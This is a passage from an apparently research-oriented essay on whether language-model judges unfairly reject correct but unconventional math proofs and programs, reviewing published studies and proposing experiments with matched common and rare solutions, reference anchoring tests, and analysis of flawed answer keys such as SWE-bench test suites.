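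The remark also groups notation with derivation, so it doesn't separate unusual wording from unusual strategy. The quick-verdict instruction to look only at the final answer should have kept judges from rejecting solutions for an unusual strategy, so it would be useful to know how many rejections, if any, involved strategy.

Gonzalez and colleagues similarly think that DeepSeek-V3 failed sound proofs at a high rate because it didn't generalise beyond standard proof templates. They also suggest that some judges gave proofs about algorithms slightly lower scores than the experts did because correct pseudo-code departed from the templates in the training data. Neither explanation rests on a measurement of how standard the proofs were.

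Differences between subjects don't clearly support the explanation either. If judges penalised departures from a template, they should be harshest where proofs vary most. Gonzalez and colleagues say that proofs in complex analysis often follow a recipe, while combinatorics requires constructing new objects. Yet on average, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored complex analysis proofs 0.14 and 0.15 below the experts, while Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max scored combinatorics proofs 0.36 and 0.30 above them. The researchers explain the complex analysis results by saying that experts accept routine steps left implicit, while judges require them to be written out, which would penalise brevity rather than unusual methods.

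Part of the pattern probably comes from how many proofs were good in each subject. A judge's mistakes mostly lower the average score when nearly all proofs are good and mostly raise it when many are bad. The models did very well in complex analysis and badly in combinatorics, so even a judge with no bias toward any method could produce differences in the same direction.

A better analysis would not need new grading, because Gonzalez and colleagues have published the proofs, the expert scores and the judges' scores. Someone could group the sound proofs of each problem by method, as described earlier, and compare how often DeepSeek-V3 failed the common and the rare ones. It failed roughly 110 of about 920 sound proofs. If a tenth of the sound proofs used a rare method, the comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap in failure rates of about 13 percentage points. The detectable gap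 would be somewhat larger after accounting for the overlap in problems, since up to five proofs address the same one. A method can also look rare by chance among so few proofs, so the experimenter would need to generate more solutions to estimate how common each method is.

When a problem asks for a proof of a false statement, the correct response is even less conventional: refuting the statement. In their qualitative analysis, Gonzalez and colleagues observe that judges often give partial credit for complying with the prompt, whereas human graders penalise false premises. A judge that does this could score an attempted proof of a false statement above a valid counterexample. An experimenter could test for this by mixing false statements into a set of true ones and formally confirming each refutation.

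### Expert solutions to research problems

Son and colleagues found the largest gap between two kinds of correct solution. They collected 70 original research-level problems from university mathematicians, each with its author's solution. They then added nine language-model solutions to each problem, four correct and five wrong. Four models each scored every solution from 1 to 10 without a reference, and the researchers averaged 64 separate scores to reduce noise.

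They report how often the expert's solution and the average correct solution each scored above the average wrong solution to the same problem. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

| Judge | Expert's solution beats the average wrong one | Average correct solution beats the average wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 47 of 70 (67%) | 60 of 70 (86%) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 37 of 70 (53%) | 58 of 70 (83%) |
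| GPT-OSS-120B | 34 of 70 (49%) | 57 of 70 (81%) |
| Qwen3-30B | 33 of 70 (47%) | 53 of 70 (76%) |

Three of the four judges did no better than chance at placing the expert's correct solution above the average wrong one. The contrast with the last column is somewhat exaggerated. An average of several scores varies less than a single score, so some gap would appear even if judges treated human and model solutions alike.

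Son and colleagues avoid this issue with another measure, the share of solutions that the judge scored above the average for the same problem. For Qwen3-30B, that share was higher for wrong solutions by language models (53%) than for correct solutions by mathematicians (46%).

Son and colleagues attribute the low scores to style. The experts' solutions were often short and relied on intuition, whereas judges can give too much weight to length and standard formatting. One example in the paper that fits this explanation is a problem asking for a certain sum of coefficients in an algebra. The expert's correct two-line solution states that the sum equals the number of special elements, that these correspond to objects called left cells, and that there are 11,504 left cells. The correct model-written solution makes the same argument in more words, so a preference for it would not be a reaction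 to an unusual method.

The judges may also have been following their prompt, which required rigour and completeness and described high-level arguments as "insufficient unless explicitly justified". Some experts supplied only a sketch or a pointer to a published result. One reduced the problem to a calculation in standard algebra without including the calculation. The prompt's scoring scale gives 5 or 6 to a partially correct solution with key arguments missing, so a low score for such a sketch is defensible even though the mathematics is right. Changing the prompt made little difference to how GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B ranked the solutions. With ProofBench's 0-to-7 grading prompt, for instance, the rank correlation with the original scores was 0.95 to 0.96.

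Terseness is probably not the whole explanation. The researchers examined 112 wrong solutions that GPT-OSS-120B had scored above average as a judge, and 80 of them skipped necessary steps. The judge evidently scored some solutions well despite their gaps, perhaps because they looked polished. To separate the possible causes, an experimenter could have a model expand each expert solution into full, conventional prose without changing the argument. If the scores rose to the level of the model-written solutions, presentation would be the cause. If they stayed low, the method would be a more plausible cause.

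### Judging a solution by what it makes possible

Son and colleagues also tried a way of scoring solutions that does not ask for an opinion about them. They give a model the problem and a candidate solution, and then ask it to solve a related problem whose answer is known. A correct solution should contain ideas that carry over, so the candidate's score is the model's success rate on the related problems:

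$$\hat{U}(C) = \frac{1}{|N|\,T}\sum_{Q^*\in N}\sum_{t=1}^{T} v(Q^*, \tilde{C}_t)$$

Here $C$ is the candidate solution, $N$ is the set of related problems $Q^*$, $\tilde{C}_t$ is the model's $t$-th attempt at one of them, and $v$ is 1 if the attempt is correct and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model attempts one related problem 64 times after reading candidate A and 64 times after reading candidate B. If it succeeds 40 times with A and 16 times with B, A scores 0.625 and B scores 0.25.

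With this method, the expert's solution beat the average wrong one in 74 to 86% of problems, depending on the model. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figure rose from 49% to 83%. The model could therefore use the experts' terse arguments even when, as a judge, it scored them poorly. A test of novelty bias might use the same method to distinguish a judge that cannot follow an unusual solution from one that can follow it but marks it down.

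The method may have its own bias toward conventional routes, though. Whoever wrote each problem also wrote the related problems, and was told to make them easy for anyone who had understood the original, for example by reusing the same key lemma. This favours solutions that take the problem writer's route. A correct solution that relied on a trick specific to the original problem would help much less with the related ones and would get a low score.

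### What reference solutions and rubrics do

A judge that is also shown a correct solution can catch errors it would otherwise miss, as GPT-4 did in the small 2023 test described at the beginning. References therefore counteract leniency, which is judges' more common mistake.

A judge given a reference solution may treat it as the only way to solve the problem. A step that isn't in the reference may look like a mistake, and a missing step may look like a gap even if the solution doesn't need it. This effect is usually called anchoring. It differs from a penalty for rarity because it would also penalise conventional solutions if the reference were unusual. In practice, the two would look the same because references tend to be standard solutions.

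Rubrics, the lists of criteria that graders score against, can have the same effect. One of the rubrics that Gonzalez and colleagues print concerns a network of $n$ points in which any set of $n/2$ points has at least $n/2 + \alpha n$ neighbours. Given $k$ sets $W_1, \ldots, W_k$, each with at least $(1-\alpha)n$ points, the solver has to prove that some path visits them in order. The standard proof keeps track of the set $U_i$ of points that a path can reach after visiting the first $i$ sets. If $U_i$ has at least $n/2$ points, then the next set is at least as large, because it consists of the neighbours of $U_i$ that lie in $W_{i+1}$:

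$$|U_{i+1}| \ge \left(\tfrac{n}{2} + \alpha n\right) + (1-\alpha)n - n = \tfrac{n}{2}$$

Under the rubric, graders must verify explicitly that the solver achieves this cancellation. But a solver could instead count the points that are lost. At most $n/2 - \alpha n$ points are not neighbours of $U_i$, so at least $(1-\alpha)n - (n/2 - \alpha n) = n/2$ points of $W_{i+1}$ remain. This argument is equally good, but it doesn't contain the line graders are told to look for. An expert would see at once that the two arguments are equivalent, but a judge that searched for the expected line might miss this. A proof that used a different idea would be even harder to match to the rubric.

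The rubric allows "equivalent structures" in place of the sets $U_i$, and the experts had instructions to credit other valid routes. The judges had to apply the rubric and first return only a number. They explained the score afterwards.

The same study provides some evidence that rubrics don't constrain judges very tightly. A second version of each rubric penalised advanced tools that a student on the course would not be expected to use. Switching to it lowered the average score that judges gave Gemini 3.0 Pro's proofs from 0.957 to 0.926, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 0.883 to 0.866. The scores given by GPT-5.2 Pro, the judge the researchers examined most closely, agreed with the experts' about equally well under both versions. The average effect of the penalty was small, but it might still have had a large effect on the few proofs that used those tools. Even then, a judge that marks down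 a method the instructions rule out is following the instructions, so the lower score isn't evidence of bias.

Giving the judge several reference solutions, and having it start with the one closest to the solution being graded, should reduce anchoring when the method is uncommon but known. This can't help when the method appears in none of the references, so the judge also needs an instruction to check such a solution step by step on its own terms. Adding more judges is less promising. The best panel of three that Laddha and colleagues assembled was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, because strong judges tend to make the same mistakes. When the researchers had three copies of a judge debate their verdicts, accuracy fell slightly. In 35 to 40% of the cases where the copies disagreed at first, the others persuaded a copy with the correct verdict to change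 it. A single judge that understood an unusual proof might well be persuaded to reject it in the same way.

### Puzzles with several valid routes

Testing for anchoring and for a rarity penalty requires problems with several correct solutions, some common and some rare. *LogicGraph* has such problems, although Wu and colleagues built it to find out whether language models can discover more than one solution.

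One of their illustrations is a puzzle about whether Emma can enter a vault. She can get in with a PIN, with a fingerprint or with a security escort, and different premises support each possibility. The escort route needs only two of the seven premises. Each route is minimal, which means that its premises are enough to prove the conclusion and that removing any one of them breaks the proof. In symbols, a set of premises $S$ is a route to the goal $G$ if

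$$S \vdash G \quad\text{and}\quad S' \nvdash G \ \text{ for every } S' \subsetneq S$$

where $\vdash$ means "proves".

Wu and colleagues build each puzzle backwards from its conclusion. They choose one of seven basic forms of argument that could lead to the conclusion and create the premises that argument needs. They then do the same for the new premises, branching at some points to create alternative routes. A language model turns the symbols into a story, and the theorem prover Prover9 confirms that every step follows and that the premises don't contradict each other. Each of the 900 finished puzzles has between 2 and 19 routes. Because the researchers construct the routes themselves, they have a complete list for every puzzle.

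Sixteen models or model versions had to find as many routes as they could. Gemini 3 Pro, the most successful, found at least one valid route in 96% of puzzles but only 60% of all the routes. GPT-5.1 found 6% of the routes. The models thus tended to find the same few routes and overlook the rest.

Wu and colleagues measure a route's rarity as the inverse of the number of models that found it, so a route that four models found counts 1/4 and one that a single model found counts 1. The same data give a novelty score of the kind used for chess moves. A route that 12 of the 16 models found scores $-\ln(12/16) = 0.29$ nats, and one that a single model found scores 2.77.

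Wu and colleagues also tested language models as judges of these derivations. Even with reference solutions, the three judges agreed with human experts on only 71 to 84% of proofs. The method that combines translation with Prover9 agreed with the experts on 95%, without references. We can't tell from these overall rates whether the judges erred mainly on rare routes. Many of the errors may have been accepting invalid proofs, since Wu and colleagues suggest that the prover does better because it catches fluent but invalid reasoning.

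### A test with common and rare routes

For each puzzle, the experimenter would choose two valid routes to the same conclusion, one that most models find and one that few find. The two should have the same number of steps and use similar forms of argument, so that neither is harder to check. The experimenter can write both from a fixed template to remove differences in style.

The minimal routes also make it easy to produce the invalid solutions that the test needs. Deleting one premise from a valid derivation, and keeping the rest, leaves a proof that no longer works. Prover9 can confirm that the remaining premises don't establish the conclusion. Each puzzle then fills all four cells of the design:

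| | Common route | Rare route |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Complete derivation | Complete derivation |
| Invalid | Same derivation with a premise missing | Same derivation with a premise missing |

The judge learns that half of the derivations taking a common route are valid, as are half of those taking a rare route, and then accepts or rejects each one. Base rates therefore can't justify rejecting valid rare derivations more often than valid common ones. If a judge does this and also rejects invalid rare derivations more often than invalid common ones, it is harsher toward rare routes in general. If it instead accepts invalid rare derivations more often, it is worse at assessing unfamiliar derivations.

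To study anchoring, the experimenter would repeat the test with different references:

| Reference shown to the judge | If the judge anchors on the reference | If the judge penalises rarity |
|---|---|---|
| None | No gap | Rejects more rare routes |
| The common route | Rejects more rare routes | Rejects more rare routes |
| The rare route | Rejects more common routes | Rejects more rare routes |
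| All the routes | Little or no gap | Rejects more rare routes |

The third row separates the two explanations most clearly, because only an anchored judge would penalize the common route. Both explanations could apply to the same judge, in which case the gap would shrink or reverse when the reference was the rare route. If the reference is one of the routes being tested, the experimenter should reword it so that the judge can't simply match the text.

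Nine hundred puzzles are enough for a fairly sensitive test. If a judge rejects the rare route but accepts the common one in 10% of pairs, and does the reverse in 5%, about 470 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The experimenter could therefore discard almost half the puzzles for lacking a well-matched pair of solutions.

A rare route in *LogicGraph* uses elementary steps to connect an uncommon choice of premises, whereas an unexpected proof in combinatorics can contain a new idea. A judge could therefore pass the test and still undervalue original mathematics, where the steps themselves are unfamiliar. Failure would be harder to excuse, because the judge could have checked every step of the argument it rejected.

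## Do judges reject working programs that look unfamiliar?

Programs are easier to check than proofs because a computer can run them. In the usual experiment, a judge is given a task description and a program, and decides whether the program meets the description. The judge can't run the program or see the tests the experimenters run on it. A program counts as correct if it passes every test, so a false negative is a correct program that the judge rejects.

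Judges reject many working programs in these experiments, sometimes more than half. None of the studies below compares common and uncommon algorithms for the same task, so they don't show how much unfamiliarity contributes to these rejections.

### Code by people and code by models

Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, had eight models judge 1,405 Java functions and 1,281 Python functions. These models had written most of the functions, and people had written the rest. The researchers first removed tasks with unreliable tests, including nine Java tasks in which an empty function passed. They also removed every task whose human-written solution failed, so all the human-written functions in the study passed the tests.

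The best judge was GPT-4-turbo, which is now several generations old. The table shows how often it accepted Java methods of each kind.

| Java methods | Accepted by GPT-4-turbo |
|---|---|
| Correct, human-written | 53% |
| Correct, model-written | about 80% |
| Incorrect (all model-written) | 50% |

(Crupi and colleagues do not report the second figure. It follows approximately from the 72% acceptance rate for all correct methods and their other results.)

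GPT-4-turbo accepted correct human code hardly more often than incorrect model code. Crupi and colleagues suggest that human-written code may be "less natural" to the judges than model-written code. They did not measure how natural either kind was, for example by computing its surprisal.

The paper's comparison of human-written and model-written programs exaggerates the difference in how judges treat them. For each source, it averages the judge's verdict (1 for correct, 0 for wrong) minus the test result. This average can't be above zero for the human-written programs, because all of them passed. Most model-written programs failed, so a lenient judge's average for them will be positive, even if the judge has no view about who wrote a program. The weakest judge, DeepSeek Coder 1.3B, accepted 82% of correct Java methods and 79% of incorrect ones, so it could barely tell them apart. Its average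 was −0.25 for human code and between 0.41 and 0.60 for each model's code.

Comparing only correct programs avoids this problem, and GPT-4-turbo's gap of about 27 percentage points remains. But the human-written methods cover all 184 Java tasks, while correct model-written methods exist only for tasks that some model solved, presumably the easier ones. Human code may also rely more on functions elsewhere in a project that the judge isn't shown. Crupi and colleagues repeated their analyses on tasks without such dependencies and found that the judges did no better overall, but they don't say whether the gap between human and model code persisted. A fairer comparison would use only tasks that both a person and a model solved.

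Other evidence suggests that judges don't reject code just because a human wrote it. Moon and colleagues studied superficial changes to human-written contest programs. Before any changes, GPT-4o accepted between 84% and 90% of the correct programs in C++, Python, Java and JavaScript. The programs solved beginners' problems and didn't depend on a larger project, which may explain much of the difference from GPT-4-turbo's 53%.

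To find out why judges rejected correct programs, Crupi and colleagues read 15 false negatives from each judge. In 33% of them, the judge had invented something, such as a faulty statement that did not appear in the program. In 19%, it had misread a statement that did appear. Less often, it based the rejection on code it could not see or on something other than correctness, such as speed. In a few cases the judge was right and the tests had missed a bug. These figures combine all eight judges, including several that could hardly do the task. The categories also don't show how unusual the programs were, and a judge may be more likely to misread a statement when the method is unfamiliar.

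### Newer judges and ordinary solutions

Later models are better at judging code. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave 26 models pairs of answers to programming tasks, one that passed the tests and one that failed. Models that reason at length before answering did best. Even Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, outperformed models of up to 70 billion parameters trained specifically as judges. The order of the two answers still affected the results.

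However, a study that asks judges to choose between two programs can't show how readily they reject working ones, because a judge that finds fault with both must still pick one and gets credit if that one works. Models also wrote all the answers in this study, so it can't test the finding about human code. The judges' accuracy varied with which model had written the answers, but this could reflect how subtle each model's mistakes were rather than how familiar its code looked.

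In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) measured how often judges reject correct programs (false negatives). They used more than 700 small Python tasks from three benchmarks, HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs, and paired each task's correct solution with a faulty version. Five models judged the programs under three prompts. The first asked only for a yes or no, the second also asked for a short explanation, and the third asked for an explanation and a corrected program if the answer was no. The table gives the percentage of correct programs that each judge rejected.

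| Judge | HumanEval: yes or no | HumanEval: with explanation | HumanEval: with explanation and fix | MBPP: yes or no | MBPP: with explanation | MBPP: with explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 35.9 | 74.1 | 87.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 | 23.2 | 34.1 | 34.7 | 35.1 | 39.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 | 34.1 | 36.0 | 58.5 | 55.7 | 62.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 | 86.6 | 84.1 | 74.7 | 91.9 | 88.2 |
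| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9 | 31.1 | 48.8 | 60.9 | 47.8 | 74.3 |

Even when they only had to answer yes or no, all five judges rejected at least a quarter of the correct programs on every benchmark. The programs were the published solutions to widely used exercises, so most were probably conventional, and the judges may well have seen many of them in training. Judges therefore reject many working programs that look familiar. A novelty penalty, if there is one, would add to these rejections.

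Some of the rejections may have been reasonable. Jin and Chen acknowledge that a short task description can allow more than one interpretation, while the benchmark's solution follows only one. The rates also vary between runs. When Jin and Chen reused the third prompt in a later experiment, Claude's rate on HumanEval was 46.0% instead of 36.0%.

These judges look strict, but GPT-4-turbo accepted half of the incorrect Java methods. The kind of error may explain much of the difference. The faulty programs in Jin and Chen's study contained inserted bugs, and GPT-4o accepted only 2 to 11% of them under the yes-or-no prompt. Crupi and colleagues also inserted bugs into programs that GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had both accepted, and each judge rejected at least 88% of the altered versions. The incorrect Java methods that GPT-4-turbo accepted were models' own failed attempts, which may contain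 mistakes that are harder to spot. A test of novelty bias should draw its bad conventional and bad unconventional programs from the same source. Otherwise, a difference between kinds of bug could look like a difference in how judges treat conventional and unconventional approaches.

### The effect of asking for explanations

On MBPP, GPT-4o rejected 184 correct programs when it had to answer only yes or no, and 451 when it also had to explain its objections and fix the program. It also accepted fewer faulty programs, but it had accepted only 19 when answering yes or no. Gemini's judgments changed much less, and Mistral became more lenient.

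These results don't show that reasoning before the verdict makes judges harsher, because the prompts asked for the verdict first and the explanation afterwards. If GPT-4o followed that order, it rejected the program before writing any criticism. The prompt itself probably biased it toward finding a fault. The success of the reasoning models that Jiang and colleagues tested suggests that reasoning before the verdict can help.

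The third prompt would be a poor choice for testing novelty bias. A judge that rejects 88% of conventional working programs can reject unconventional ones at most 12 percentage points more often, so even a severe bias against them would look small. The experimenter should ask for a verdict or a probability without asking for repairs.

### Which objections would an unusual algorithm attract?

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 false rejections by the main objection in the judge's explanation. The most common, at 48.2%, was that the program's logic was wrong or lacked a step, often with no example of an input on which it would fail. Another 14.1% relied on requirements that were not in the task, 13.2% concerned supposed mistakes at boundaries, such as using "less than" instead of "less than or equal to", and 11.7% were based on a misreading of the task. The remaining 12.8% covered several other categories,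 including style, imagined crashes and efficiency, which was rarely the main objection.

The study did not vary the algorithm, so what follows is inference. Suppose the task is to find the largest sum of any unbroken run of numbers in a list. For 2, −5, 4, 1, the answer is 5, from the last two numbers. Here are two programs that solve it:

```python
def solve_a(xs):
    best, cur = xs[0], 0
    for x in xs:
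        cur = max(x, cur + x)
        best = max(best, cur)
    return best

def solve_b(xs):
    best, total, low = xs[0], 0, 0
    for x in xs:
        total += x
        best = max(best, total - low)
        low = min(low, total)
    return best
```

The first program uses the textbook method, which tracks the best sum ending at the current number and starts again whenever the earlier numbers would lower it. The second keeps a running total from the beginning of the list and subtracts the smallest total seen so far, which leaves out the opening stretch with the lowest sum.

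A judge that expects the textbook method might say that the second program forgets to restart the sum. This objection to the program's logic would fall in the most common category, and it is easy to make against any program that lacks an expected step. The judge might also claim a boundary error because the program updates `low` after `best`. That order is correct, and reversing it would give the wrong answer for a list of negative numbers, but checking this takes some work. An unusual method could therefore attract these objections either because the judge compares it with a template or because its details are harder to check.

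Invented requirements and misread tasks should depend more on the task description, so they might be about as common for both programs. Complaints about efficiency are harder to predict. Reference solutions to small exercises are seldom slow, which could be why the judges rarely mentioned speed. Judges would have more reason to object to an unusual program that tried every possible run of numbers, and they would be right if the task set a strict time limit.

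As in chess, a judge's stated reasons are weak evidence of why it gave a verdict. Jin and Chen used GPT-4o to look for explanations that contradicted their verdicts, and found 61 in GPT-4o's own judgements. In 93% of these, GPT-4o had rejected the program even though its explanation suggested the program was correct.

Jin and Chen also tried a remedy that should suit unusual algorithms because it compares only programs' outputs. When a judge rejected a program and offered a corrected version, they ran both and overturned the rejection if the two behaved alike or only the "correction" failed. Across the five judges, the average false-negative rate fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP, with a small rise in accepted faulty programs. But the checks included the benchmark's own tests, which the correct programs were bound to pass, so the improvement would probably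 be smaller where the only available tests came from a language model.

### Unfamiliar form

Moon and colleagues changed how programs looked without changing what the programs did. They collected 200 contest problems in each of five languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go), with one correct and one incorrect human solution to each, and removed all comments. They then changed each program in six ways. Four of the changes added comments, one replaced the variable names with random letters, and one inserted a function that the program never used.

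In the earlier example, random names made Claude 3.5 Sonnet more lenient, and the same happened in 80% of the combinations the researchers tested. Renaming shifted accuracy by 4.3 percentage points on average. If judges simply marked down strange-looking code, they should have accepted fewer programs after the renaming.

The leniency grew with the length of the names, and random one-character names made Gemini 2.0 Flash harsher. An experimenter could separate the effect of length from that of strangeness by comparing random 24-letter names with meaningful ones of the same length.

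The unused function changed accuracy by 3.1 points on average, but in no consistent direction. For example, GPT-4o accepted fewer correct Python programs after the change (77.7% instead of 84.7%), while Gemini accepted slightly more. With eight unused functions, Gemini accepted 89.3% of correct programs, up from 79.7%, and 53.4% of incorrect ones, up from 36.5%. The added code again made the program both longer and more complicated, so the cause is uncertain.

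Comments could have much larger effects. A comment that misdescribed the program's task lowered GPT-4o's acceptance of correct Java programs from 86.5% to 59.8%. An experimenter comparing algorithms should therefore remove comments, since rare methods are more likely to have comments explaining them.

Crupi and colleagues seem to have found that rewriting has the opposite effect. They took 332 programs that GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had both accepted and made a small change to each that didn't affect its behaviour, such as changing the type of loop or swapping two independent lines. GPT-4-turbo then rejected 21% of the Java programs and 36% of the Python ones. But because the sample included only accepted programs, verdicts could only get worse. To find out how much of the drop came from the rewriting, they would have needed to resubmit the originals too.

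Both studies show that a judge's verdict can depend on a program's form, but neither varies the program's strategy. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) comes a little closer. It found that judges gave less weight than developers to "Domain-Specific Detail and Technical Creativity" when choosing between chat answers. But this category combines creativity with detail, and the benchmark is what developers preferred, not whether the code worked, so developers could be overvaluing creative answers.

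### A test by algorithm group

A direct test would compare several working algorithms for the same problem. The two programs above are an example, although the problem they solve is too well known to be a good test item.

The experimenter needs problems with thorough tests and more than one practical solution. *Idea First, Code Later* (Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful template. Its 83 contest problems are not hosted on the major programming websites, so a judge is less likely to have memorised them. Each problem comes with the official tests, an expert's description of the intended algorithm, and the number of human teams that solved it, which gives a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on any judge. For a small sample of model-written plans, an expert recorded whether each plan was correct and which techniques the plan and the official solution used. The same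 procedure could identify correct programs that use different techniques from the official solution.

Several models would then write many programs for each problem. The experimenter keeps those that pass the tests and groups them by method. If 80 of 100 working programs use the method in `solve_a` and three use the one in `solve_b`, their novelty scores are 0.22 and 3.51 nats. (Tests can also reject correct programs, which would leave some unusual methods out of the sample.)

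Too few programs may use a rare method, but the experimenter can get more by asking a model to use that method by name. *AlgoVeri* (2026) shows how to check the resulting programs. Its tasks require a particular algorithm, so a formal tool verifies each program and then a language model checks that it uses that algorithm. Naming the method also lets one model write the common and rare versions in the same style. The novelty scores should still come from programs that models wrote without being told which method to use.

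The two programs in each pair should be close in length, say within 10%, with no comments and the same formatting and naming style. Both should also finish well within the problem's time limit, and the prompt should tell the judge that limit. Otherwise, rejecting an unusual algorithm for being slow might be justified.

The failing programs should contain comparable mistakes. In the example, changing the first value of `best` from `xs[0]` to 0 breaks both programs in the same way, because each then returns 0 when every number is negative. The four cells would look like this, with hypothetical acceptance rates:

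| | Common method | Rare method |
|---|---|---|
| Works | `solve_a` as printed: 88% | `solve_b` as printed: 76% |
| Fails | `solve_a` with `best` starting at 0: 15% | `solve_b` with `best` starting at 0: 15% |

Half of the programs in each column work, and this judge has that information. It rejects failing programs at the same rate in both columns, but it rejects 24% of the working programs that use the rare method and 12% of those that use the common one.

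Programs of equal length can still differ in how hard they are to understand, so the experimenter would repeat the test with a short, neutral description of the method attached to every program. The description would explain why the method solves the problem but would not say whether the program implements it correctly. As in the second round of the chess test, any remaining gap would be less likely to come from differences in difficulty.

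Jiang and colleagues prompted general-purpose models to write their own solution before judging, then compare the candidates with it. This step could help a judge find bugs, but the judge could also anchor on its own solution, as it might on a reference. To distinguish anchoring from a penalty for rare methods, the experimenter can run the test with and without this step and record which method the judge used in its own solution.

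With one pair from each of the 83 problems, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 14 percentage points, assuming the judge accepts one program and rejects the other in a fifth of the pairs. Detecting a gap of 10 points would again take about 155 pairs. Some contest problems will have only one practical method, so the experimenter would need to start with a considerably larger collection.

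## Can the answer key itself be unfair to unusual solutions?

The test designs described so far use an engine, a proof checker or a test suite as the answer key that supplies the true values. If the key is wrong mainly about rare solutions, its errors can reverse the result.

Suppose 100 programs solve a problem correctly by unusual methods, but the test suite used as the answer key wrongly fails 30 of them. Judge A accepts all 100, while judge B rejects exactly the 30 that fail the tests. Measured against the key, judge A appears to have accepted 30 faulty programs and judge B appears to have made no mistakes, although A was right every time and B rejected 30 correct programs. This makes a faulty key the most serious threat to the measurement. Collecting more data won't expose the error, because a larger sample only makes the same wrong result look more certain.

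### How the key's errors change the measured rates

Suppose a judge rejects 20 of the 100 correct programs, so its real false-negative rate is 20%. The experimenter counts only the 70 programs that pass the tests as correct, so the measured rate depends on how many of the 20 rejected programs are among those 70. The sample also contains 100 unusual programs that don't work. The key correctly fails all of them, but the judge accepts 10, so the judge's real false-positive rate is 10%.

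| Where the judge's 20 rejections fall | Among the 70 that the key passes | Among the 30 that the key fails | Measured false-negative rate | Measured false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently of the key's errors | 14 | 6 | 20.0% | 26.2% |
| Mostly on programs that the key also fails | 2 | 18 | 2.9% | 16.9% |
| Only on programs that the key passes | 20 | 0 | 28.6% | 30.8% |

If the judge's acceptances are independent of the key's errors, the measured false-negative rate is correct, but the judge still looks far too lenient because it accepts 24 correct programs that the key labels faulty. If the judge and the key tend to reject the same programs, the measured false-negative rate falls to almost zero.

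In general, let $r$ be the judge's real false-negative rate, $k$ the share of correct programs that the key fails, and $q$ the share of those wrongly failed programs that the judge also rejects. The measured rate is

$$m = \frac{r - kq}{1-k}$$

In the second row, $q$ is $18/30 = 0.6$, so $m = (0.20 - 0.18)/0.70 = 0.029$.

The measured novelty penalty changes too. Suppose the same judge rejects 10% of correct conventional programs and the key makes no mistakes on those, so the real gap is 10 percentage points. With independent errors, the measured gap is also 10 points, but in the second row it is −7 points, and the judge seems to favour unusual programs.

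Independence is plausible when a test fails for a reason unrelated to the program's method, such as a fault in the test machine. It is much less plausible when someone wrote the tests with the standard solution in mind and the judge also compares programs with it.

### Tests that fit only one version of a fix

Even tests that experts have reviewed can fail correct programs. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks from real Python projects. A model receives a problem description and the project's code, and has to write a fix. The tests come from the change the project's own developers made. Before OpenAI released the set in 2024, three experts checked each task for unfair tests and unclear descriptions.

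OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second audit, covering 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required specific implementation details that were not in the description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description, and 5.1% had other problems.

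One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The developers' fix happened to add a function named `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name. A working fix that uses another name fails before any test of its behaviour runs. In another task, the developers fixed three problems at once and the tests check all three, but the description covers only one.

The 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark, because the audit selected tasks that a strong model often failed. But even if the 362 tasks outside the audit were all sound, the 82 flawed ones would make up 16% of the benchmark.

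OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. A review by software agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249. Some of these tasks don't reject correct work but have misleading descriptions or tests that let incomplete fixes pass. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, one person's audit of the full set, estimates that 15 to 24% of tasks are unsolvable because the tasks are ambiguous or their tests are too narrow.

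These audits count flawed tasks rather than wrongly failed programs, and they don't compare common methods with rare ones. A test that requires the name `get_annotation` fails nearly every independent solution, even ordinary ones. Such a task is mostly useless for a study of novelty bias because it supplies few programs labelled correct. Tests that pass common solutions but fail rare ones are more dangerous to the study.

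OpenAI's findings also suggest that judges and answer keys can share errors. For some tasks, the leading models it examined could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only` that the description did not ask for, and the model's reasoning shows it recalled the parameter from the project's later release notes. A judge that had memorized the same information could reject a valid fix because it differs from the one the developers wrote. Because the tests would reject the fix for the same reason, the judge's error would be scored as correct.

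Contest problems avoid the difficulty with function names because their tests check only a program's output. These tests can still be unfair when a task has several right answers. Suppose the task is to find two numbers that add up to 10 in the list 3, 6, 4, 7. A program that reads from left to right and stores each number it reads will return 6 and 4. A program that sorts the list and works inwards from both ends will return 3 and 7. Both are correct, but a test with "6 and 4" as the expected output would reject the second program's answer. A fair test would check that the two numbers are in the list and add up to 10.

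### Tests written by language models

An experimenter who needs thousands of tests may ask a language model to write them. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works. They collected 2,464 programs for 164 small Python tasks and used an existing, thorough test suite to label 1,560 of them correct and 904 wrong. Several models then wrote test suites from the task descriptions alone, in one attempt and without reasoning first.

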